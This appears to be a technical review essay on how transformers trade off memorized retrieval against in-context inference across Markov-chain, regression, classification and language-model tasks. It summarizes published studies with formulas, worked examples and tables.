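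Bigram inference arrives later in training when the training sequences are longer. Gibson and colleagues derive a scaling relation between sequence length, L, and arrival time from a simplified attention-only transformer, and confirm it in a standard transformer. A likely reason for the delay is that early in training, attention spreads almost evenly over the whole context, so the few earlier positions that matter get a smaller share in longer sequences. If the delay affects inference more than retrieval, a larger L should also raise the lower threshold.

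### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues approach the same facts by treating training as a Bayesian choice between the memorizing predictor, M, and the generalizing predictor, G, without looking at circuits. M has the lower loss on the training tasks, but it is more complex because it contains all of those tasks.

The derivation starts from Bayes' rule in logarithmic form:

ln(odds for M) = ln(prior odds for M) + (log-likelihood of the training data under M − log-likelihood under G)

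For an ideal observer, the last term would grow in proportion to the number of training steps, t, because every sequence favors M by about the same amount. But neural networks learn less from each new step as training goes on, and their loss typically falls toward its limit as a power of the amount of data, t^(−α). If so, the evidence accumulates as t^(1−α).

The second assumption is that networks prefer simple solutions, which sets the prior. Each predictor gets a prior probability that falls exponentially with its complexity, raised to a power β. Putting the two together gives

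ln(odds for M) = γ × t^(1−α) × ΔL − (S_M^β − S_G^β)

The symbols have these meanings:

- ΔL is the average loss of G on the training tasks minus the average loss of M.
- S_M and S_G are the complexities of the two predictors, meaning roughly the length of the shortest description of each.
- α sets how quickly further training steps lose their value as evidence.
- β sets how strongly a difference in complexity counts.
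- γ converts the accumulated difference in loss into log-odds.

The share w of the memorizing predictor in the network's output then rises with the log-odds along the same S-shaped curve as before. (The complexity has the symbol S here because K already stands for the number of tasks.)

Early in training, t is small and the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the network generalizes. The loss term grows with t, and once it outweighs the complexity term, the network memorizes. Adding tasks makes M more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, so the change comes later. This trade-off between loss and complexity therefore produces both the diversity threshold and transience. It also explains why a network would learn a generalizing strategy even when memorizing would give a lower training loss.

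Only α, β and γ are fitted. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the formula predicts their networks' outputs almost perfectly, both at the combinations of training steps t and task diversity K used for fitting and at others. The predictions at unseen combinations are more persuasive than the fit itself, but they test only how the strategies change with t and K, not whether complexity is the reason.

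The formula gives the time at which memorizing takes over by setting the log-odds to zero:

t\* = [(S_M^β − S_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Wurgaft and colleagues predict from their account that this time grows faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and they find such a trend. The urn task shows how this can happen. By the earlier estimate for urns with eight symbols and 128 draws, learning an urn from scratch adds about 9 nats to the loss per sequence, and recognizing a stored one adds about ln K. The advantage of memorizing is then about 4.8 nats with 64 urns and 2.1 nats with 1,024. If complexity is proportional to K (β = 1) and α = 0, going from 64 to 1,024 urns multiplies the complexity by 16 and divides the advantage by 2.3, so t\* grows about 37-fold. With α = 0.5, it would grow nearly 1,400-fold.

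The faster growth depends on the fitted constants as well as on the trade-off. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, 16 times as many tasks would only quadruple the complexity term, and t\* would grow about 9-fold.

### Where the explanations disagree

The trade-off also accounts for some results it wasn't designed to explain. Neither unigram nor bigram inference depends on the training chains, so under the same formula, their differences in loss and complexity don't depend on the number of chains, K. The change from unigram to bigram inference should therefore come at the same step for any K, as Park and colleagues and Gibson and colleagues observe. Making unigram counts useless increases the advantage of bigram inference, so the change should come sooner, as Edelman and colleagues found.

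The accounts part ways over what happens at the two ends of the range of K:

| | Race and storage limit | Loss against complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Few chains | The network never forms bigram inference | Generalizing comes first but may be too brief to notice |
| Intermediate K | Inference lasts for a time proportional to 1/(K₂ − K)² | Inference lasts for a time that grows faster than K |
| Very many chains | Inference lasts forever | Memorizing wins eventually, if the network can store the tasks |
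| Does the order of events matter? | Yes | No |

When there are few chains, the race account fits the Markov-chain results better, because the networks of Gibson and colleagues never pass through bigram inference below the lower threshold. A formula that compares only M and G does not account for a strategy that takes hundreds of steps to form. The urn task has no such strategy because the network needs only symbol counts, which may be why the formula works so well there.

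The accounts also differ on whether a network's training history matters. In the formula, the preference depends only on t, K and the constants. In a race, a strategy that forms first can prevent another from forming. Park and colleagues leave open whether bigram inference could emerge with fewer than 64 chains if something blocked retrieval, or whether the circuit is already there but unused. Disabling retrieval would answer this, but they don't know how to do it cleanly. A simpler experiment would train a network on thousands of chains until it learned bigram inference, then continue training it on only 16 of them. If the network kept bigram inference for a while, that would mean the order of events matters.

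With very many chains, the period of generalization might become infinite at a particular number of chains, K₂, or it might only become very long. If K₂ is 1,000, the storage-limit formula makes the period 25 times as long with 900 chains as with 500. If the period instead grew as K², where K is the number of chains, it would be only 3.2 times as long. Far below K₂, the two are much harder to tell apart, and the storage-limit formula gives faster-than-proportional growth only when K is above a third of K₂. A faster-than-proportional trend therefore doesn't favor one account over the other unless the measurements come close to K₂.

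Both accounts could be right about different parts of the process. The complexity of M depends partly on how many weights the network needs to store the chains. A network without enough weights can't have M at all, so the formula would apply only when the network has enough.

### What can compete along a prompt

The history of training limits the changes of strategy that a longer prompt can produce. For the standard ten-state setup of Park and colleagues, the possibilities are roughly these:

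| Training | Main strategies available | Possible change on a longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Unigram inference | None |
| K = 4, long training | Bigram retrieval | Little or none |
| K = 16 or 32, long training | Bigram retrieval, unigram inference | Retrieval to unigram inference on new chains |
| K = 64 to 1,024, after inference forms | Bigram inference, bigram retrieval | Retrieval to bigram inference |
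| K = 2,048, standard run | Bigram inference | None |

The fourth row is the most interesting because both strategies are strong and make different predictions for new chains. This situation is temporary, so an experimenter looking for a crossover has to choose the checkpoint carefully.

On chains seen in training, bigram retrieval is the best predictor at every context length, but its advantage over bigram inference varies with length. By a rough estimate for ten states, the loss of bigram inference is about 0.26 nats per token above the true chain's at 50 tokens and 0.1 nats above it at 400. Retrieval from 128 chains has nearly identified the right one by 50 tokens, so replacing inference with retrieval reduces loss more at 50 tokens than at 400. If a network can treat the two lengths differently, retrieval should replace inference on shorter prompts first. During part of training, the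 network would then use retrieval on short prompts and inference on long ones, even for seen chains. Testing this requires fitting a separate mixture at each length, on checkpoints from the period when retrieval is replacing inference.

Training could also set the prompt length at which a network changes strategy. If a network shifts its weighting of the strategies as the prompt grows, it starts from the log-odds for retrieval that it built up in training. In the two-state example, with a new chain that stays in the same state with probability 0.7, starting odds of 1,000 to 1 for retrieval gave a crossover at 61 tokens. Doubling the log-odds, to odds of a million to 1, would move the crossover to about 110 tokens. Since the log-odds keep growing with training, the same chain would need longer and longer prompts to bring out the inference strategy, and a test that stopped at 100 tokens would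 make it look as if the network had lost that strategy.

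## Does the same change happen in linear regression?

In linear regression, a prompt is a list of solved examples followed by an unsolved one, which is closer to how people prompt a language model than a Markov chain is. Both strategies again have short exact formulas. In theory, a model moves from retrieval to inference as the number of examples grows. There is less evidence from trained networks, because the main regression experiments average the error over every prompt length.

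### The task and the two predictors

For each sequence, a program picks a hidden weight vector w, a list of d numbers. It then produces pairs of an input x (another d random numbers) and an output y:

y = w · x + noise

Here w · x is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². The network is given n input-output pairs and one more input, and has to predict that input's output. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual outputs. Each hidden vector w is a task, so a network trained on K fixed vectors has K training tasks. A new task is a fresh vector from the same normal distribution, which has mean zero and variance 1 in every entry.

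Retrieval averages the stored vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. Its usual name here is the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE:

estimate of w = Σₖ vₖ wₖ, where vₖ is proportional to exp(−Eₖ / 2σ²)

Eₖ is the total squared error of stored vector k on the examples in the prompt. With a noise variance of 0.25, an extra squared error of 1.15 divides a vector's weight by ten.

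Inference is ridge regression, which estimates w from the prompt alone:

estimate of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

The rows of X are the n inputs, y lists the n outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate toward zero, but its influence fades as examples accumulate. Without it, this would be ordinary least squares. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) compares networks with these two formulas because dMMSE is the best possible predictor for the stored vectors and ridge regression is the best possible predictor for new ones.

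### One hidden slope

With d = 1, the hidden vector is a single slope. Suppose a model has memorized the slopes −1 and +1, the true slope is 0.3 and the noise variance is 0.25. Every input is 1, and the outputs average 0.3.

Each example adds 2 × 0.3 / 0.25, or 2.4 nats, to the log-odds of +1 against −1. After n examples, the average of the two slopes, weighted by their probabilities, is tanh(1.2n), where tanh is an S-shaped function from −1 to 1. Retrieval therefore starts at 0, the midpoint of the stored slopes, and reaches 0.83 after one example. Ridge regression estimates 0.3n/(n + 0.25), which is 0.24 after one example.

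The last column of the table shows a model that weighs the two predictors by Bayes' rule, starting from odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of retrieval. Each example shifts the log odds away from the stored slope of +1 and toward ridge regression by 0.7² / (2 × 0.25), or 0.98 nats, minus a small amount because ridge regression has to estimate the slope. The entries are distances from the true slope.

| Examples | Retrieval | Ridge regression | Mixture that weighs the evidence |
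|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The mixture shows early ascent, with its error more than doubling over the first three examples. Ridge regression overtakes retrieval between the eighth and ninth examples.

The table leaves out the noise in individual prompts. Averaged over many noisy prompts, ridge regression also gets worse at first on this slope. Its mean squared error rises from 0.09 with no examples to 0.16 with one, and drops below 0.09 with three. The true slope is close to zero, where ridge regression starts, so a single noisy example adds more error on average than it removes. Averaged over all slopes from the normal distribution, the error only falls, dropping from 1 to 0.2 after the first example. An early rise in error on one hand-picked task is therefore weak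 evidence of retrieval.

### What trained networks do

Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on vectors of eight numbers, with up to 16 examples in a sequence and a noise variance of 0.25. Their main network had eight layers and saw 128 million sequences, whatever the number of tasks. (Their paper writes M for the number of tasks, K here, and K for the number of examples.)

When trained on up to about 64 tasks, the network had nearly the same error as dMMSE on those tasks and much higher error than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, its error moved toward that of ridge regression on both seen and new tasks. The dMMSE estimator also approaches ridge regression as the number of tasks grows, but much more slowly. At these larger task counts, the network was therefore somewhat less accurate than dMMSE on its training tasks but much more accurate on new ones.

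Raventós and colleagues looked for a threshold in K by keeping K fixed and increasing the number of training sequences. More data moved the network toward dMMSE when K was below the threshold and toward ridge regression when K was above it. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main network and about 2,900 for a smaller, four-layer network. Stronger weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, lowered the threshold. More layers or longer token vectors raised it, as one would expect if retrieval depends on storage.

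Raventós and colleagues called the behavior above the threshold non-Bayesian because it isn't the best response to the training mixture. In the later loss-and-complexity account of Wurgaft and colleagues, ridge regression is Bayesian too, with a different prior. The threshold also depends on how long the network is trained. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on 1 to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply, with a noise variance of 0.125. At intermediate numbers of tasks, error on new tasks fell and then rose again as training continued.

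The small networks in the 2023 paper had already shown part of this. With up to 1,024 tasks, they came closest to ridge regression and then moved away, and the training step at which they were closest grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. With more tasks, they were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. This exponent describes when a network begins to leave ridge regression, while the faster-than-proportional growth that Wurgaft and colleagues report is in how long the change to memorizing takes, so the two results don't conflict.

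Carroll and colleagues also checked whether dMMSE and ridge regression are the right formulas to compare the networks with. They recorded every network's outputs, at many points in training, on 512 sequences from a task that all the networks shared, and computed the directions in which these outputs varied most. The second-strongest direction lined up with the difference between dMMSE and ridge regression, although the calculation used neither formula. The top two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation, so the networks also differed in ways that the difference between the two formulas doesn't capture.

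Neither paper's main measurements give a crossover in n, because they average over all 16 positions. Carroll and colleagues note that the two formulas differ most when there are few examples, especially when there are no more than eight, the number of unknowns in w. By a rough estimate, identifying one of 64 stored vectors takes about three examples, and one of 16,384 takes about seven. Ridge regression needs at least eight to determine w. Near the threshold, memorizing saves hardly any examples, which helps explain why networks there gain so little from it.

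As with Markov chains, retrieval alone can make the error on a new task rise and then fall. By a rough estimate for 64 stored vectors, the squared distance from the retrieved vector to the new task's vector starts at about 8, rises to around 10 after two or three examples, and falls to around 5 as more examples identify the nearest stored vector.

### One predictor that does both

The mixture in the table contains two separate predictors, but in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee get a similar change from a single predictor. They assume that the training tasks come in groups, each normally distributed around its own center, so the prior covers every possible vector but favors those near the centers. They then derive the best possible prediction for such data.

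The examples in a prompt change the prediction in two ways. Re-weighting raises the probability of the groups that fit the examples. Shifting moves each group's center toward the vector that the examples imply. The prediction uses the average of the shifted centers, weighted by the new probabilities. With one slope and inputs of 1, the shifted center of a group that started at c is

(c + δ × n × average output) / (1 + δ × n)

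where δ is the variance of the tasks within a group divided by the noise variance.

Suppose the two groups center on −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. Then δ = 0.01/0.25 = 0.04. The outputs average 0.3 as before.

| Examples | Estimated slope | Distance from 0.3 | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
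| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.56 |

Re-weighting settles on the group around +1 within two examples. Shifting takes 25 examples to cover half the remaining distance to 0.3. Lin and Lee use "task retrieval" for the stage in which re-weighting dominates and "task learning" for the stage in which shifting dominates.

If the correct slope is 0.3, the error rises and then falls, which is early ascent. If the examples are flawed demonstrations of a slope of 1, the error falls and then rises, which is bounded efficacy. The estimates are the same in both cases, and only the slope counted as correct differs.

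This change is also much slower than the one in the mixture, where ridge regression took over within a few examples because evidence for a separate predictor grows exponentially. Here, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + 0.04n), and there is no crossover between predictors.

Lin and Lee's theory also gives each group its own typical inputs, which can mislead the predictor. In one of their settings, the prompt's inputs center on +1 and the true slope is +1. One training group has inputs around +1 but a slope of −1, and the other has inputs around −1 and a slope of +1. On average, each input adds about 2 nats in favor of the first group, which has the wrong slope, and each output removes only about 1. The wrong group gains weight and retrieval dominates up to 32 examples, so the error rises, and only shifting can then reduce it.

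They prove that, for the ideal predictor, early ascent must occur if predictions based on the most misleading group are worse than the model's predictions with no examples, and if the tasks inside each group are close enough together. In a separate test, ten-layer transformers trained on about 7.7 million sequences came close to the ideal predictions, but the gap grew with the number of dimensions or groups.

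Lin and Lee suggest the same explanation, retrieval of the wrong task, for a dip in GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. They also gave GPT-3.5, a successor to GPT-3, one example of a question translated from English into Korean, followed by a second English question. The model answered the second question in Korean instead of translating it. Both cases fit the explanation, but an unfamiliar layout could also have caused them.

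### An addition test on GPT-4

Lin and Lee looked for bounded efficacy in GPT-4 by giving it sums with a question mark in place of the operator, such as 48(?)73=122. The hidden rule was a + b + 1, with both numbers between 10 and 99, so every example contradicted ordinary addition, which served as the stored task. The table shows their error rates converted into shares of answers.

| Examples | Answers a + b | Answers a + b + 1 | Other answers |
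|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% | 29.8% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% | 3.7% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |

With no examples, GPT-4 often replied that the problem was missing information, which accounts for many of the other answers. After two examples, it mostly added, completing 21(?)33 with 54 when given the example above and one more. After eight, it mostly applied the new rule, completing 81(?)36 with 118. The new rule overtook addition between four and eight examples.

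As the theory predicts, error on addition falls at first and then rises. This tests only the shape of the pattern, because nobody can compute GPT-4's prior over arithmetic rules or the δ that would determine where the crossover occurs. The two stages also don't account for about a third of the answers after one or two examples, which follow neither rule. Still, GPT-4 kept using addition even though a single example rules it out if the examples are correct, so it acted as though they might contain errors.

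Min and colleagues had found that random labels barely hurt language models in prompts with at most 32 examples. Lin and Lee then tried longer prompts on the same kind of classification tasks, using GPT-4 and four openly available models, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B and two sizes of Llama 2. Error began to climb after far fewer examples with random labels than with true labels. The true-label prompts were just as long, so length alone can't explain the difference.

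### When more examples only help

Not every model that learns regression in context changes its strategy. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analyze a network with linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns relevance scores into weights adding up to one. The network is simple enough to give an exact formula for the error in the limit of many dimensions. As a function of the number of test examples, n, it has the form

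error = noise variance + a/n + b

Training determines a and b, and the prompt's length affects only the middle term. Longer test prompts can therefore only reduce the error, until it levels off at b above the noise.

This is because the network multiplies a fixed matrix by a summary of the prompt, which is mainly the average of output times input over the examples. A longer prompt makes that average more accurate but doesn't change the matrix. Retrieval by dMMSE requires weights that change exponentially with each stored vector's total error, and a fixed matrix can't produce them.

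The same network does have a threshold in task diversity. If the tasks vary in every direction, the threshold is at K = d, where K is the number of training tasks and d is the number of input dimensions. The network memorizes its training tasks below this threshold and generalizes above it. Letey and colleagues show that the threshold persists when the tasks vary more in some directions than in others. So a network can go from memorizing to generalizing as K grows without changing strategy partway through a prompt.

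The formula also shows why n and L need separate treatment. Error falls steadily as the number of test examples, n, increases, but increasing the length of the training sequences, L, can make the trained network worse.

### When the examples resemble each other

All of these calculations in more than one dimension assume that the inputs in a prompt are independent. In eight dimensions, the same input eight times over reveals only one fact about w, apart from averaging out the noise, while eight different inputs can determine all of it. Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, put a number on this loss for a linear-attention model. If the inputs are correlated with their neighbors, n examples work like a smaller number of independent ones:

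effective n = n × (1 + ρ) / (k₂ + ρ)

Here ρ is the noise variance, and k₂ measures how correlated the examples are. It is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example, including itself, averaged over all the examples. When the inputs are independent, k₂ = 1, so the formula gives n.

Suppose the correlation between two inputs is 0.61 for neighbors and shrinks by the same factor with each further step. Then k₂ is about 2.2, and with a noise variance of 0.01, every 100 examples in a long prompt count as about 46. If the correlation between neighbors is 0.82, they count as about 20. Simulations with other attention designs, including the standard one, matched the formula well. The formula holds only for fairly weak correlations, which don't extend over a fixed share of the prompt as it grows.

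The error instead falls if the final input, whose output the model must predict, is also correlated with the examples. This is because the most similar examples then provide more information about the answer. Letey and colleagues find a modest improvement with linear attention and a much larger one with standard attention, which can give the most informative examples more weight.

Their model has only one strategy, so they don't test whether correlation between examples moves a crossover. If a network changes strategy once it has enough evidence about w, the first result implies that it would need more examples before changing when those examples resemble each other. At a correlation of 0.61 between neighboring examples, a crossover at 20 independent examples would move to about 43.

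## Does the same change happen in classification?

In classification, the prompt lists items with their labels, and the model has to label one more item. Small transformers again learn one strategy that relies on memorized tasks and another that relies on the prompt. Training conditions clearly affect which one a network uses. The main experiments don't test whether a trained network changes strategy as its prompt gets longer, so that question remains open.

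### Recalling a label or copying it

The simplest version fixes K random items and their labels before training. Each training prompt contains n item-label pairs followed by a query, which is one of the same items without its label.

The network can use a retrieval strategy, recalling the query's label from its weights, or an inference strategy, finding the matching item in the prompt and copying its label. Both give the right answer on training data, so they have the same training loss.

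Researchers can use conflicting labels to tell whether a network recalls a label from its weights or copies it from the prompt. For example, if item X always had label 24 in training and item Y always had label 25, a test prompt can pair X with 25 and Y with 24, then ask for the label of X. The network will answer 24 if it recalls the label and 25 if it copies it. They also test copying with new items, which have no label stored in the weights, and recall with prompts that leave out the queried item, so that there is nothing to copy.

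Extra examples matter less here than in the earlier tasks, because the network can either recall a stored label from the query alone or copy the label from a single matching pair. Bigram inference requires evidence from hundreds of tokens.

### Training data that favor copying

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues asked why language models learn to use their prompts without being trained to. They gave a 12-layer transformer eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a query image. The standard dataset had about 1,600 classes, each a character drawn by 20 people. In "bursty" prompts, the query's character and one other character each appeared three times among the examples, so the network couldn't just choose the most common label.

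Copying improved and recall got worse as the share of bursty prompts rose and as the number of classes grew from 100 to 1,600. Adding rotated and flipped characters, for 12,800 classes in all, improved copying further. Varied drawings of each character also improved copying, apparently because they made memorizing harder.

The two strategies coexisted when some classes were much more common than others, with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, roughly like those of words in a language. The network recalled the ten most common classes and copied labels for new ones, but it never memorized the rare classes.

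Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained for up to 50 million steps and found that copying peaked and then faded, even though every training prompt contained a matching example. The training loss kept falling throughout. The conditions that produce copying therefore don't guarantee that it lasts.

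Adding layers had no consistent effect on this loss of copying, but adding classes slowed it. With 256,000 drawings in total, copying peaked higher and faded more slowly with 12,800 classes of 20 drawings than with 1,600 classes of 160. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent copying from fading.

### A race between two parts of the network

Copying can also appear suddenly during training. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, trained a two-layer attention network on prompts of eight items, with 32 possible labels. The network first learned to guess among the labels in the prompt, which raises accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Its accuracy then jumped as it formed an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier copy of an item and copies what followed it.

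The guessing stage seems to help models learn to copy. When every prompt contained each possible label once, guessing among them gave no advantage, and only two of six runs of a simplified model learned to copy. The jump to copying happened during training, at a fixed prompt length. Copying didn't fade in Reddy's runs, but he suggested that larger networks might lose the ability by slowly memorizing the training data.

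In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) reduced the problem to one attention layer followed by an MLP. Their standard prompts had 100 pairs and two possible labels. The network recalled labels without learning to copy when there were fewer than roughly 10,000 stored items, but copied without recalling well above that threshold.

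They explain this as a race between learning to copy and memorizing the items. At first, attention spreads almost evenly over the prompt, so the matching pair gets only about 1/n of it. Copying therefore improves at a rate proportional to c/n, where c is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. The value of c starts at one half and shrinks as the MLP memorizes the items. If it reaches zero too soon, the model has no error left from which to learn copying.

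The threshold follows from two quantities. The amount of learning that copying needs grows in proportion to n. The amount available before the MLP finishes memorizing grows roughly as K^0.7, an exponent that Nguyen and Reddy measured in separate experiments. Setting the two equal gives

threshold K ∝ n^(1/0.7) = n^1.43

Networks trained at several prompt lengths gave a measured exponent of 1.41. This strongly supports the race explanation, because the prediction came from an experiment on the MLP alone. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random starting weights. In about 250 runs with 9,666 items, most networks either learned to copy fairly early or never learned to.

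Nguyen and Reddy's MLPs could memorize up to 50,000 items, so a lack of storage didn't cause the threshold. Nguyen and Reddy left open the possibility that it could in other networks, and Gibson and colleagues later found both a race and a storage limit in the Markov-chain task.

The effect of penalizing large weights is less settled. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, copying faded only when the penalty was heavier on the attention layer than on the MLP, but in Singh and colleagues' work the penalty seemed to preserve copying. The two results are compatible if the penalty weakens whichever part of the network it is applied to more heavily. Nguyen and Reddy note that the effect is hard to work out in larger networks, where one penalty affects many circuits.

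Wurgaft and colleagues used a similar task but added noise to the items, so the query and its match were no longer identical. Their loss-and-complexity formula had a mean agreement of 0.92 with the networks' predictions, and it reproduced both the threshold in K and the later loss of copying. The fit doesn't distinguish this account from the race, since both predict that more items favor copying.

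### Recall that still needs the prompt

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on 12,800 classes, with two pairs in each prompt. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, they showed that the strategy that replaces copying in these networks depends on the prompt, whereas the early studies had treated recall as independent of it.

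On prompts with swapped labels, the networks first gave the copied label and later the stored one. But they almost never recalled the stored label unless it appeared somewhere in the prompt. The fully trained network chose the right label over the other one 98.7% of the time when the right label was in the prompt but attached to the wrong item. When the right label was absent, the network was correct 0.08% of the time, compared with 0.008% for a random guess among all the labels. The network used its memory to choose between the labels in the prompt, which is closer to retrieval in the Markov-chain task than to pure recall.

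The two strategies also share parts. In both, the second layer attends to a label in the prompt and copies it to the output, and the first layer determines which label that is. In copying, the first layer gives each label information about the item just before it, so the second layer can match that item to the query. In recall, each label attends to itself in the first layer, and the second layer attends to the label that the query had in training.

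To test this, Singh and colleagues replaced the second layer at earlier stages of training with its final version. After the initial learning phase, the modified networks behaved almost like the originals, including the change from copying to recall. So that change came from the first layer.

Sharing a layer with recall helps copying emerge. A network trained on data that only copying could solve got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from a network that had ended up using recall. The order matters too, because a network that had fully learned recall never learned to copy when they moved it to data that allowed both. This complicates Nguyen and Reddy's assumption that recall and copying use separate parts, although their network had an MLP to store labels in and this one didn't.

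Singh and colleagues also found that copying persisted when the query and the matching example were identical drawings of a character. This held both in the small networks and in 12-layer networks with eight pairs per prompt. In the standard task, the two are different drawings of the same character, which makes copying slightly less reliable than recall.

A network can also lose a prompt-based strategy that does more than copy. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), the network had to work out from the examples how the classes differed. This ability appeared and then faded when the training data reused 4, 8 or 16 fixed sets of classes.

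### What happens with longer prompts

The number of pairs in the prompt varies between these studies, but the main experiments change it only by training a new network.

| Study | Pairs in the prompt | How the number varies |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 8 | Fixed |
| Singh and colleagues, 2023 | 8 | Fixed |
| Reddy | 8 | Fixed |
| Nguyen and Reddy | 100 as standard | A separate network for each length |
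| Singh and colleagues, 2025 | 2, or 8 in larger networks | Fixed |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | 127 and 383, among others | A separate network for each length |

Longer training prompts make copying harder to learn. Nguyen and Reddy found that the typical time to learn it grows in proportion to the prompt length n, and *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that the circuit forms later when the context is longer. In Nguyen and Reddy's scaling law, a network learns to copy only if the number of items is above a threshold, and doubling the prompt from 100 to 200 pairs raises that threshold from about 10,000 to about 27,000. With 15,000 items, a network trained on 100 pairs should therefore copy, while one trained on 200 should recall. Because this compares two networks, it isn't a crossover within one network.

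For a single network, Nguyen and Reddy's simplified model allows a rough prediction. It adds the evidence from recall and copying, measured as log-odds between the two labels. If the matching pair gets a times as much attention as any other pair, and s is the strength of copying, the average evidence for the copied label is

s × a / (a + n − 1)

Suppose that a is 400, s is 5 and recall contributes 2 in favor of the stored label. With swapped labels, copying contributes 4.9 at 8 pairs and 4.0 at 100, so the network copies. At 1,000 pairs, copying contributes only 1.4, so the network recalls the stored label. The network switches from inference to retrieval at about 600 pairs, the reverse of the change in the Markov-chain and regression tasks. The other pairs here are distractions that provide no evidence about the query's label.

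Whether the same change happens in classification depends on how the prompt grows. If half of the prompt's pairs always match the query, the matching pairs together get a/(a + 1) of the attention at any length, so there is no crossover.

A more capable network could instead change from recall to copying as the context grows. It could compare each label in the prompt with the stored one and switch after enough mismatches, since each mismatch would be evidence that the stored labels don't apply. Nguyen and Reddy's model can't do this because its recall depends only on the query. Training doesn't encourage it either, because the labels in these training prompts always agree with the stored ones.

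Most of these networks would also not have been trained on longer prompts. Unlike the Markov-chain models, these classifiers are trained only on the final query, usually after the same number of pairs. The small networks in the 2025 paper by Singh and colleagues learn a separate vector for each position, so they have none for positions beyond the training length. Nguyen and Reddy's network doesn't encode position, which makes it the easiest to test. One could train it on prompts of mixed lengths, then swap the labels and measure how often it copies at each n.

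## Do language models go from recognizing a task to learning it?

In a language model, the closest counterparts of retrieval and inference are task recognition and task learning. Researchers can't write either as a formula, so they separate the two by changing the labels in the prompt.

### Three kinds of labels

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, define task recognition by the information it leaves out. A model that only recognizes a task uses the inputs and the labels in the prompt, but not which label goes with which input. A few film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest sentiment classification. The model then applies what it learned about sentiment in pretraining, its original training on a large body of text. Its prediction would be the same if the inputs and labels came as two separate lists:

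p(answer | query, pairs) = p(answer | query, list of inputs, list of labels)

Task learning means acquiring a new mapping from inputs to labels, so it depends on the pairs. Three kinds of prompts separate the two abilities:

| Condition | Label for a positive review | Ability it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | "positive" | Both |
| Random labels | "positive" or "negative", at random | Recognition only |
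| Symbols | "1" in one prompt, "0" in another | Learning |

In the symbol condition, Pan and colleagues also remove any wording that describes the task. They reassign the symbols for every prompt, because even a symbol can carry associations from pretraining. For example, models tend to treat "0" as negative.

The experiments used 16 classification datasets, which covered sentiment, toxic language, topic or stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another. They tested four sizes of GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights) and two model families from Meta, LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion), with up to 32 examples in the prompt.

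When the labels were random, accuracy barely changed with model size or the number of examples. With only eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 model scored about 10 percentage points above guessing, and the smallest OPT model scored about 5 points above it. Task recognition therefore appears in small models and improves little with more examples.

With symbols, the small models did about equally well at every prompt length, while the large ones improved with more examples. At eight examples, accuracy was mostly lower with symbols than with random labels, but at 32 the largest models did much better with symbols. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their accuracy with correct labels, although the OPT results varied a lot. LLaMA-65B also improved but stayed further behind. The gains were smaller for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is harder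 than judging sentiment.

For the largest models, accuracy with symbols as labels overtakes accuracy with random labels as the prompt grows. This looks like the crossover in small transformers, but the two accuracies come from different prompts. Symbols remove the familiar labels that recognition relies on, and random labels leave the model nothing to learn. The crossing shows that learning from 32 examples can give better answers than recognition alone. It doesn't show that a model given ordinary labels switches from recognition to learning, because both mostly lead to the same answer with those labels.

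### Why wrong labels can do so little harm

The experiments by Min and colleagues with random labels also explain what the examples contribute if not the right answers. They list four things that a prompt can convey:

- which label goes with which input
- what the possible labels are
- what kind of text the inputs are
- the format, in which a label follows each input

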